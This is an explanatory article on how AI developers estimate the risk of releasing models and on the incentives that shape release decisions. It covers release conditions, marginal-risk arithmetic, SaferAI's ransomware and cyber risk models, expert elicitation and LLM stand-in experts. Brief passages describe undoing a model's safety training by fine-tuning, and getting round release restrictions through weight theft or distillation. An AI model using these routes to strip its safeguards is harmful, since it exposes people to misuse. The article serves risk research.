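# Quantitative risk analysis and incentive mechanisms for AI model release

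## What a release decision involves

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether to make a trained AI model available to others, and if so to whom, in what form and when. Quantitative risk analysis estimates numerically how much harm each option could add. Incentive mechanisms are rules, such as liability for damage or a duty to insure against it, that change what the developer gains or loses so that the safer choice is in its interest. The two subjects belong together because an estimate of harm has no effect unless someone with the power to withhold the model has a reason to act on it.

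A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that store what the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. As safeguards, developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they may also run separate filters that block such requests before the model answers. Who holds a copy of the file matters a great deal, because a person with a private copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

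### The forms of release

A developer can choose among six release conditions.

| Release condition | Who gains access | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and systems | All use | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Trusted access | Vetted outside users | Each account and its requests | One user's access, or everyone's |
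| Defender-first window | Selected defenders at first, the public later | The defenders' use, if the developer hosts the model | Hosted access during the window; afterwards it depends on the form of public release |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who meets the terms of service | Requests, though at a scale that makes review harder | Accounts, single features or the whole service |
| Open weights with default safeguards | Anyone able to download and run the file | Almost nothing once the file runs elsewhere | Official downloads and future versions; existing copies stay in use |
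| Open weights without default safeguards | The same people, with no refusals to remove | Almost nothing | The same |

A developer can reverse a release as long as the weights stay on its own servers. In June 2026, Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the government lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5 two weeks later, and that Anthropic could then redeploy it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If Anthropic had published the weights, taking its own service offline would not have stopped others from running their copies.

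Withdrawing a model ends further use of the service, but users keep whatever they have already learned or built. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists theft of the weights, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation (training another model on the hosted model's answers) as ways around a restriction. Internal use also carries risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities tools for alerting outside authorities when a developer's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold.

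A developer that releases a model's weights openly loses control of them permanently, because nobody can recall a published file, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gathers experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training with a small amount of further training (fine-tuning). In some of them, harmless training data was enough to weaken the safeguards. One team did the same to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so hosting does not fully protect a model, but a developer can shut such a service down. Licence terms do not restore control over released weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted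 Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

Commey distinguishes open weights with default safeguards from open weights without them because the safeguards' effect depends on who the misuser is. A sophisticated attacker will strip the defaults, so the two conditions are the same for that attacker. A casual one may not bother, or may not know how. But keeping the defaults gets in the way of some legitimate work.

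Unlike the other conditions, a defender-first window concerns timing. The developer first gives the model to defenders, such as people who protect computer systems, so that they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a recent example. The window may end with public hosted access or with open weights, which leave the developer in very different positions.

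### How release became a graded choice

Much of the modern debate goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and wrote passages of plausible English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news, impersonation and automated spam as possible abuses, and the company withheld the full model and published a version with 117 million parameters instead. OpenAI called the decision an experiment that might turn out to be wrong and conceded that some other researchers could reproduce the result.

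In May 2019, OpenAI adopted "staged release", a plan to publish larger versions of the model one at a time and study the effects of each before publishing the next. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with outside partners in AI and security. It said it had considered, among other factors, how easily people could use each size to produce coherent text, how soon others would replicate the model, and what evidence of misuse had appeared. In August, it published a version with 774 million parameters and said that its partners' research and the observed use of that version would influence its next step.

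OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale, and the average was 6.07 for the medium-sized model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two scores made it more inclined to release the full model. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though another group of partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

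This is an early example of reasoning about what a release adds to what is already available, and it has two recurring weaknesses. First, a credibility rating measures how convincing a text seems, but nobody had worked out how much harm a convincing text does. Second, small steps add up. The last step was 0.19 points, but the two together came to 0.84, and the last one looked small against a baseline set by OpenAI's own earlier release. OpenAI published the weights at each stage, so no stage could be reversed, but staging the release gave it time to observe.

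OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which lets approved customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this arrangement as an early example of a general approach, in which a developer lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the underlying information, a file they could copy. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, through the model's training or procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

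Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to argue against relying on partial disclosure. Microsoft researchers worried that the chatbot gave offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which let them do everything with it. No amount of disclosure allowed only the good uses. Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Shevlane accepts this concern and replies that outside bodies or regulators could make the decisions about access.

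*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are also public. (The term "hosted access" usually includes API access, since the developer keeps the weights in both cases.) More open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control. Solaiman doubted that a developer can reliably limit a download to approved people, because recipients pass files on. A staged release can also fail if the weights leak, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access.

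In a risk estimate, the number of people able to misuse a model depends on how easily they can use it as well as on the release condition. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability, meaning what a developer has put out, from accessibility, meaning who can in practice use it. It breaks accessibility down into resources, technical usability and utility (for instance, whether the model works well in a person's language). Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised processors to run locally, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. A closed model with a free chat window could reach far more people, including malicious users with few technical skills. But the expense of hardware is a weak barrier, because users can rent it, outside companies host open models for a fee, and, according to the same study, a small distilled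 version of DeepSeek's R1 model ran on a personal computer.

Some companies now decide how to release each model separately. Meta has published the weights of one model and kept a more advanced one proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Inc. Russia reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for open weights, has adopted a policy that lets it withhold the weights of its most capable models and assess hosted access separately.

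### Risk, baseline and marginal risk

Comparing release conditions by the harm they add requires a definition of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as the harm that arises from a particular sequence of events and calculate it as a product:

risk = frequency × probability × harm

Frequency is how often someone starts the sequence, probability is the chance that it is then completed, and harm is the damage if it is. Together they give an expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm.

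Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals attempt a certain online fraud 1,000 times a year without any help from AI. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time and then costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm of one attempt is 0.98 × $0 + 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, and of a year's attempts $1 million. Existing AI models make the fraud somewhat easier, and a new model would make it easier again:

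| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Existing AI models | 1,100 | 3% | $50,000 | $1,650,000 |
| Existing models and the new release | 1,200 | 4% | $50,000 | $2,400,000 |

The baseline risk of the release is the harm expected without the new model, $1.65 million a year. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, here $750,000 a year. Some studies use a different baseline. Murray and colleagues start from a world with little or no use of AI, as do Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and the harm above that baseline is $1.4 million a year. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a developer who wants a low number has a reason to prefer the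 first. Marginal risk can also shrink without anyone becoming safer. If a rival publishes an equally capable model first, the new release adds almost nothing, but fraud still causes $2.4 million in harm a year.

Expected harm alone doesn't show whether a risk comes from a rare disaster or from frequent smaller losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $750 million disaster has the same expected annual harm, $750,000, as fifteen additional frauds a year averaging $50,000 each. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity, which distinguishes the two cases.

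The added harm also depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. If the developer hosts the model, notices the fraud after three months and withdraws access, the harm stops at about $190,000. If the weights are open, the developer can't withdraw access, and at the same rate the harm reaches $3.75 million over five years. This comparison assumes that the developer notices the fraud and that the fraudsters find no replacement.

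### Estimating harm and acting on the estimate

Estimating how much harm a release would add requires evidence about how many people would try to cause harm with the model, how often they would succeed, and what they could have done without it. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company deploying any very capable model necessarily accepts some risk, perhaps a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Someone must therefore also decide how much added risk is acceptable.

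What would lead a developer to act on the answer is a question of incentives, and a perfect estimate would not settle it. Commey writes the payoff of a private laboratory as

U = π − χJ

where π is the profit from a form of release, J the harm that follows from it and χ (the Greek letter chi) the share of that harm which the laboratory itself bears. Let the release in the invented example bring in $400,000 a year. A developer that bears none of the added $750,000 gains by releasing. One that bears all of it loses $350,000. The decision flips where χ is about 53%.

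Raising χ to 100%, so that the developer pays for all the harm, does not guarantee the right decision, though. If users would gain $1 million a year beyond what they pay, the release would bring society a net benefit of $650,000, but the developer would still hold the model back because the harm would exceed its own profit. An incentive mechanism has to deal with benefits the developer cannot capture as well as harms it does not pay for.

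A release decision also depends on what other developers do. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker safety conditions, it puts pressure on its competitors to match them. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

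## How a quantitative risk model is built

Calculating the expected harm of an online fraud requires a number of attempts, a chance of success and a loss per success. A real release decision needs figures with some evidence behind them, and a risk model is a way to produce them. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard, such as an AI model's ability to find flaws in software, to a harm, such as a company's losses. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to the scenario. They complain that most published estimates measure only what an AI model can do and leave out who would use it, against whom, and with what result.

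SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a six-step method that covers both parts. As Murray and colleagues set it out, the analyst must:

1. choose a small set of scenarios, each with its own actor, target and method of attack;
2. break each scenario into the number of actors, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does;
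3. estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI;
4. choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI model, such as benchmark scores, that can serve as evidence about the quantities;
5. ask experts how each quantity would change as those scores rise;
6. combine the answers by simulation into a distribution of annual harm.

The expected harm of a scenario is then

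annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The method is meant for misuse of AI in cyber attacks and weapons development, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI, although a loss-of-control scenario has no AI-free baseline to start from. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method in detail to cyber attacks, with nine risk models. The ransomware model illustrates each step.

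### Choosing the scenarios

The SaferAI researchers sort cyber attacks by actor, target and vector (the method of attack). They classify actors on a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, which runs from OC1, amateur efforts by hobbyists, to OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states. They define targets by grouping the sectors on official US and UK lists of critical infrastructure. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. They favour attacks that have been common and that AI seems likely to help with.

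This way of choosing doesn't work for attacks that nobody carries out today, because a baseline of zero actors and zero attempts gives an expert nothing to scale up. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new threats need a different approach. Until there is one, these risk models would understate the risk of a release that made a new kind of attack possible.

### Breaking an attack into steps

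Engineers have two standard ways of analyzing how an accident could happen. An event tree starts with an initial event and works forward, branching wherever more than one thing could happen next. A fault tree starts with the unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, an event tree would begin with one attempted break-in and follow it to each possible ending, most of which are failed attacks. A fault tree would begin with the locked files and list everything that had to happen for the attack to succeed.

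Murray and colleagues work backward, much as in a fault tree. Where the attacker needs every one of several steps, an AND gate joins them and their probabilities multiply. Where any of several routes would do and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate joins them, and the chance of success is one minus the chance that every route fails. If two independent ways into a network work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

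1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

Sometimes trying one route rules out the others, and then a CHOICE gate counts only the route the attacker picks.

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. A step enters the risk model only if failing at it would end the attack. Each probability assumes that the attacker has completed the step before. If sᵢ stands for success at step i, and B for the AI model's benchmark score, then

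P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where the upright bar means "given".

Because the risk model multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, a long attack can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. If an attack has nine steps and each succeeds 74% of the time, the whole attack succeeds less than 7% of the time. If AI raises one step to 90%, the attack's overall chance of success rises to only 8%, but if AI raises all nine to 90%, it rises to 39%. An AI model that helps somewhat at every step can therefore add much more risk than one that solves a single step completely.

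Modellers have to judge how finely to divide an attack into steps. Experts find a narrow step easier to estimate than a whole attack, and dividing the attack makes it easier to see where AI helps and where more research would reduce the uncertainty. But an expert who estimates the whole attack can allow for routes that a list of steps leaves out. Experts may also picture different mechanisms behind the same narrow step, in which case the product of their estimates describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop dividing once an expert can reasonably estimate each piece. They also avoid splitting a step when there are good data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

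### The baseline for a ransomware scenario

In the ransomware scenario, the attackers are criminal groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources, and the victims are small and medium-sized firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues estimate for a world without significant use of AI that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed and that a success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

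10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The estimate is 2,000 attempted attacks, of which 128 succeed. Most of the damage from each successful attack is the cost of recovery, estimated at $650,000. Ransom adds an expected $165,000, assuming that 30% of victims pay and that their payments average $550,000.

The evidence for these inputs is uneven. Criminals do not publish their failures, and many victims do not disclose attacks. Security companies' figures for the average ransom in 2024 and early 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, partly because they cover different types of victim. The researchers gave ranges as well as best estimates and had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, they once secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. Murray and colleagues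 report that he objected to all three.

They also compared the ransomware baseline with outside data. The baseline implies that each group collects $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. They estimate that roughly 3,000 people do this work. If each brought in that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, and the analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers only ransoms, not the recovery costs that make up about four-fifths of the estimated harm.

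### From benchmark scores to expert estimates

Nobody has directly measured how much a given AI model changes the success rate of ransomware groups, so the method needs indirect evidence, called key risk indicators. This evidence could come from comparing people's performance on a task with and without AI, having specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour, or collecting reports of real incidents. Murray and colleagues prefer benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and apply to any AI model, including future ones. Studies with human participants give richer evidence, but they are expensive and describe one AI model that will soon be out of date.

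The researchers chose two of two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. The benchmarks sometimes fit poorly with the quantities in the risk model. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine scenarios depend on it. Cybench is also the indicator for the size of a ransom, though Murray and colleagues concede that the two are probably only weakly related.

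Placing a real AI system on the scale requires another approximation. The experts' estimates assume that a system able to solve a hard task can also solve every easier one, which real systems don't always do. BountyBench has no official difficulty ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

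The next step is expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. For each quantity, an expert considers an AI model for which a certain task is the hardest it can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten), and estimates what the quantity would be if attackers had full use of that model. The researchers follow the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

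- Investigate: each expert studies the background material and makes estimates alone.
- Discuss: the group compares estimates and argues about the reasons for them.
- Estimate: each expert makes a second set of estimates, again alone.
- Aggregate: the researchers combine the second set.

Experts first make their estimates alone, so that a confident speaker doesn't set everyone's starting point. They then discuss the estimates, which exposes cases where two people have read a question differently. For each estimate, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies within the range. Asking for the range and confidence level separately is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people asked for, say, a 90% range tend to make it too narrow.

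Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. In the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. That made 50 estimates per round, each consisting of four numbers. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

In the discussion, experts identified limits on crime that no hacking benchmark measures. Some doubted that better AI would produce many new ransomware groups, because newcomers mostly lack reputation and money. LockBit, a gang that supplies ransomware to partners, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old, public ransomware code instead of joining a partnership. Experts also disagreed about how many attacks groups would attempt. AI could greatly shorten the technical work, but a group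 that attacks more often also attracts more police attention.

Because the procedure is laborious, the human experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity professionals. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the humans'.

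### From best guesses to a distribution

The table uses the simulated experts' most likely values to estimate the added annual loss in the ransomware scenario for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a hypothetical system that solves the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks. The probability of success is the product of the most likely values for the separate steps. For simplicity, the number of attempts stays at its baseline of 200.

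| Quantity | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual loss | $102 million | $238 million | $454 million |

On these figures, the AI of late 2025 adds $136 million a year to the losses without AI. If attackers can already use AI of that level and a developer releases a system that solves the hardest tasks, the marginal risk of the release is $454 million − $238 million = $216 million a year.

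The $136 million estimate is very uncertain. The simulated experts' 90% range for the number of groups using late-2025 AI was about 4 to 58. Across that range, the annual loss runs from $79 million, which is below the baseline, to $1.15 billion, if nothing else in the table changes.

The range is also lopsided, and this affects the average. For counts and sums of money, the researchers describe each expert's uncertainty with a PERT distribution, a curve with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

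μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the number of groups is at least 4, at most 60 and most likely 12. The mean is then (4 + 4 × 12 + 60) / 6 = 18.7, which is higher than the most likely value because there could be many more than 12 groups. Using 18.7 groups instead of 12 raises the annual loss to $370 million and the added loss from $136 million to $268 million. Experts tend to give their most likely value when asked for a best guess, so multiplying best guesses together can badly understate expected harm.

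Monte Carlo simulation covers the whole range of possible inputs by repeating the calculation many times with different values. In each run, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, a flexible distribution limited to values between 0 and 1. After 100,000 runs, the average of the results is the expected annual loss, and the share of runs above $1 billion is the estimated probability that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion.

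Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert matters because a person who expects AI to help attackers in one way often expects it to help in others. For example, two experts might agree on 200 attempts per group and $0.8 million per success, but one expects 10 groups and a 6% success rate, for a loss of $96 million, while the other expects 40 groups and a 20% success rate, for a loss of $1.28 billion. The average of their totals is $688 million. Averaging their inputs first would give 25 groups, a 13% success rate and a loss of $520 million, and would hide that the experts' totals differ by a factor of 13. A decision-maker who could tolerate a loss of $700 million but not $1.2 billion needs to know about that disagreement more than about either average.

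The distribution describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, but does not show how much losses vary from one year or one attack to the next. A few attacks may cause enormous damage, and Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total in such cases, so they recommend modelling extreme events separately. The risk model also does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that had become more likely to work.

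### Results of the nine cyber risk models

The scenarios run from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a leading state's best cyber unit.

| Attacker | Target and attack | Expected annual loss with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Smaller firms and banks; deceptive emails and altered invoices | Higher than baseline, with the largest rise of the nine |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Data-rich organisations; theft of data and extortion | Higher |
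| One to three criminals (OC2) | Smaller firms; theft of passwords for resale | Higher |
| Criminal group (OC3) | Banks and online services; flooding them with traffic | Higher |
| Criminal group (OC3) | Smaller firms; ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal group (OC3) | Large firms; ransomware | Lower |
| State-level institution (OC4) | Regional electricity company; sabotage | Higher |
| State-level institution (OC4) | Major electricity company; sabotage | Higher |
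| Leading state's top unit (OC5) | Weapons and aerospace company; espionage | Lower |

Murray and colleagues report that expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and were significantly higher still with AI that had mastered the benchmarks. The size of the increase did not clearly depend on the attackers' skill, so the results support neither the view that AI mainly helps beginners nor the view that it mainly helps experts.

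The two decreases in estimated risk, for espionage and large-firm ransomware, are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead very skilled attackers and slow them down, which would lower the risk a little. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. In the PERT example, a range of 4 to 60 with a most likely value of 12 has a mean of 18.7. If the range shrinks to 8 to 20 and the most likely value stays at 12, the mean drops to 12.7, which lowers expected harm by about a third. The part of the decreases that came from narrower ranges is not evidence that AI made those attacks less dangerous.

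To find which quantities AI changed most, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the things that contributed to it. Because the risk model multiplies its quantities together, each quantity's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its value with AI to its value without AI. In the ransomware calculation above, the higher probability of success accounts for 64% of the rise from $102 million to $238 million, the extra groups for 22%, and the greater damage for 14%.

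The number of actors, the probability of success and the damage each mattered a great deal in some of the nine risk models and little in others. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest source of change, because the simulated experts expected attackers to run short of infrastructure and to worry about the police. The total number of attacks rose most in the amateur email scenario and the data-theft scenario. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied widely. A safeguard aimed at one part of an attack may therefore help much more in one scenario than in another.

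Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransomware scenario, and the estimated risk depended heavily on which group answered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and costs were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the model multiplies these quantities, two that are each 70% too low make the total 91% too low. The humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were therefore much larger, in places more than ten times as large. All the results for the other eight scenarios come from simulated experts, so they may be too low, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparing the two groups also doesn't test how well either group's estimates match reality.

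Two assumptions limit how well the results can inform a release decision. The first is that defences stay as they are while attackers adopt AI, which tends to overstate the harm if defenders adopt it too. The second is that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI model, either by evading the safeguards of a hosted model or by altering an open one. The risk models therefore produce the same estimate for trusted access as for open weights. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimate by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If that probability were one in four, the $136 million that late-2025 AI adds to ransomware losses would fall to $34 million. The exposure scalars used to compare release conditions make a similar adjustment.

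### Estimating in orders of magnitude

A method that has nine experts work through hundreds of numbers for one kind of ransomware attack cannot cover everything an AI model might do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a less precise method that covers more risks. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the events that lead to them, and it has long been used in nuclear power and aerospace. Analysts in those industries can often divide a system into parts and combine the parts' known failure rates, but a neural network has no parts comparable to a power grid's generators, lines and transformers. SaferAI's method avoids this difficulty by dividing the attacker's task into steps and treating the AI model as something that changes the odds at each one.

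In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, an assessor starts with the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as use other software), and considers what hazards each could create. The assessor then traces pathways from those hazards to harm in society, and records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system. Because the method doesn't start from attacks that are already common, it is more likely to include new ones.

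For the likelihood of a harmful scenario they suggest a formula with only three factors, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model has some dangerous capability, a 10% chance that someone would misuse that capability, and a 5% chance that the misuse would cause serious harm. Multiplying these gives a one in a thousand chance of serious harm. If each estimate could be up to three times too high or too low, the true chance could be anywhere from one in 27,000 to about one in 37.

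With so much room for error, a precise probability would be misleading, particularly for rare disasters with no historical record. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors choose one band spanning an order of magnitude for likelihood and another for severity, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. Assessors then use a matrix to combine the two bands into one of ten risk levels. Touzet and colleagues call this kind of approach semi-quantitative and cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses similar scales to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks.

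Bands are good for identifying which risks deserve attention, but they are too coarse for some release decisions. In the ransomware calculation, annual losses of $102 million, $238 million and $454 million would all fall into a band from $100 million to $1 billion, so a release that nearly doubled the harm could leave the rating unchanged. SaferAI's method can show that difference, although the uncertainty in its estimates is often wider than the band. A developer could use bands to screen many risks and apply SaferAI's more demanding method only to the few scenarios in which a factor of two would change the decision.

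## How far the estimates can be trusted

SaferAI's risk models depend on expert judgement at almost every stage, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them. Researchers have tested several of these judgements, usually on a small scale. Experts who agree about what an AI model can do in a test still disagree widely about what it would let a criminal do, and this is harder to fix than the arithmetic.

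### What a reviewer can catch

Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and told the expert reviewing them that some values might be false, but not which ones. They had raised the chance that attackers get malicious code running from 50% to 85%, and the chance that they then gain administrator rights from 70% to 90%. He called both a little high and suggested about 60% for the first. They had also cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he said he wouldn't expect this step to hold attackers up much. Each time, his view was closer to the original value than to the false one.

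This is encouraging, but three successes by one person establish very little. A reviewer who catches half of all errors would have a one in eight chance of catching all three. This reviewer was also on the alert, and Murray and colleagues published his comments on the three false values only, so outsiders can't tell how many of the nine genuine values he disputed. If he had objected to six of the twelve values at random, there would be a one in eleven chance that they included all three false ones.

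The false values were also a long way from the originals, so the check doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a smaller error, such as 60% in place of 50%. Five errors of that size in a row would make an attack look two and a half times as likely to succeed. The reviewer's agreement with the original values also doesn't make them right. In their notes on all three steps, the researchers warn that the source material is weak.

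### From a benchmark score to a probability

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of the next judgement, translating test scores into probabilities. The study covered one step of one attack, in which a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large American company must build and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. For each of five Cybench hacking puzzles, taken in order of difficulty, experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

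The researchers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, seven finished, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate alone, discuss it and revise it. Their revised estimates were:

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
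| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The estimates in the last three rows come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. Combining the groups, the researchers concluded that AI at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

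The combined figures merge two incompatible opinions. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that a puzzle is an isolated problem, whereas real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the hardest puzzle, Group A's average is 47 percentage points above the baseline and Group B's is 13, so the estimated uplift differs by a factor of 3.6. Discussion also brought the members of each group closer to agreement, so the five answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from whether a puzzle was hard to whether it resembled a real network.

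Some of the pilot's problems came from its design. The puzzles came in ascending order, so several experts felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new one. They also weren't sure whether the imagined model could solve a puzzle once or every time. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the second and third puzzles because a puzzle can take people a long time just by being tedious. For the later study of nine cyber attacks, the researchers defined reliable success and gave the experts far more time, but these changes don't settle whether puzzles are good evidence about crime.

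Murray and colleagues reply that a risk model is partly meant to expose such disagreements. They think tests closer to real attacks, or studies of people working with and without AI, might resolve this one, but more hacking puzzles would not. Exposing disagreements is a good reason to model the risk, but until this one is resolved, a developer has no number to act on.

### Language models as stand-in experts

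A single risk model can take a human panel up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used a language model instead for eight of its nine cyber scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for this approach. (Delphi methods are a family of elicitation procedures that includes the IDEA protocol.) Language models have learned from a large technical literature and have shown some skill at calibrated forecasting. They can also produce thousands of estimates cheaply, and other people can rerun the procedure and inspect the reasoning.

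In SaferAI's version, each simulated expert has a written profile, such as that of a "red team operator" who attacks companies' systems to test their defences. The language model first analyses what solving a given benchmark task implies about an AI model's abilities. It then sets a plausible range, criticises its own estimate and settles on a number. Its instructions include a warning that it has been overconfident in the past.

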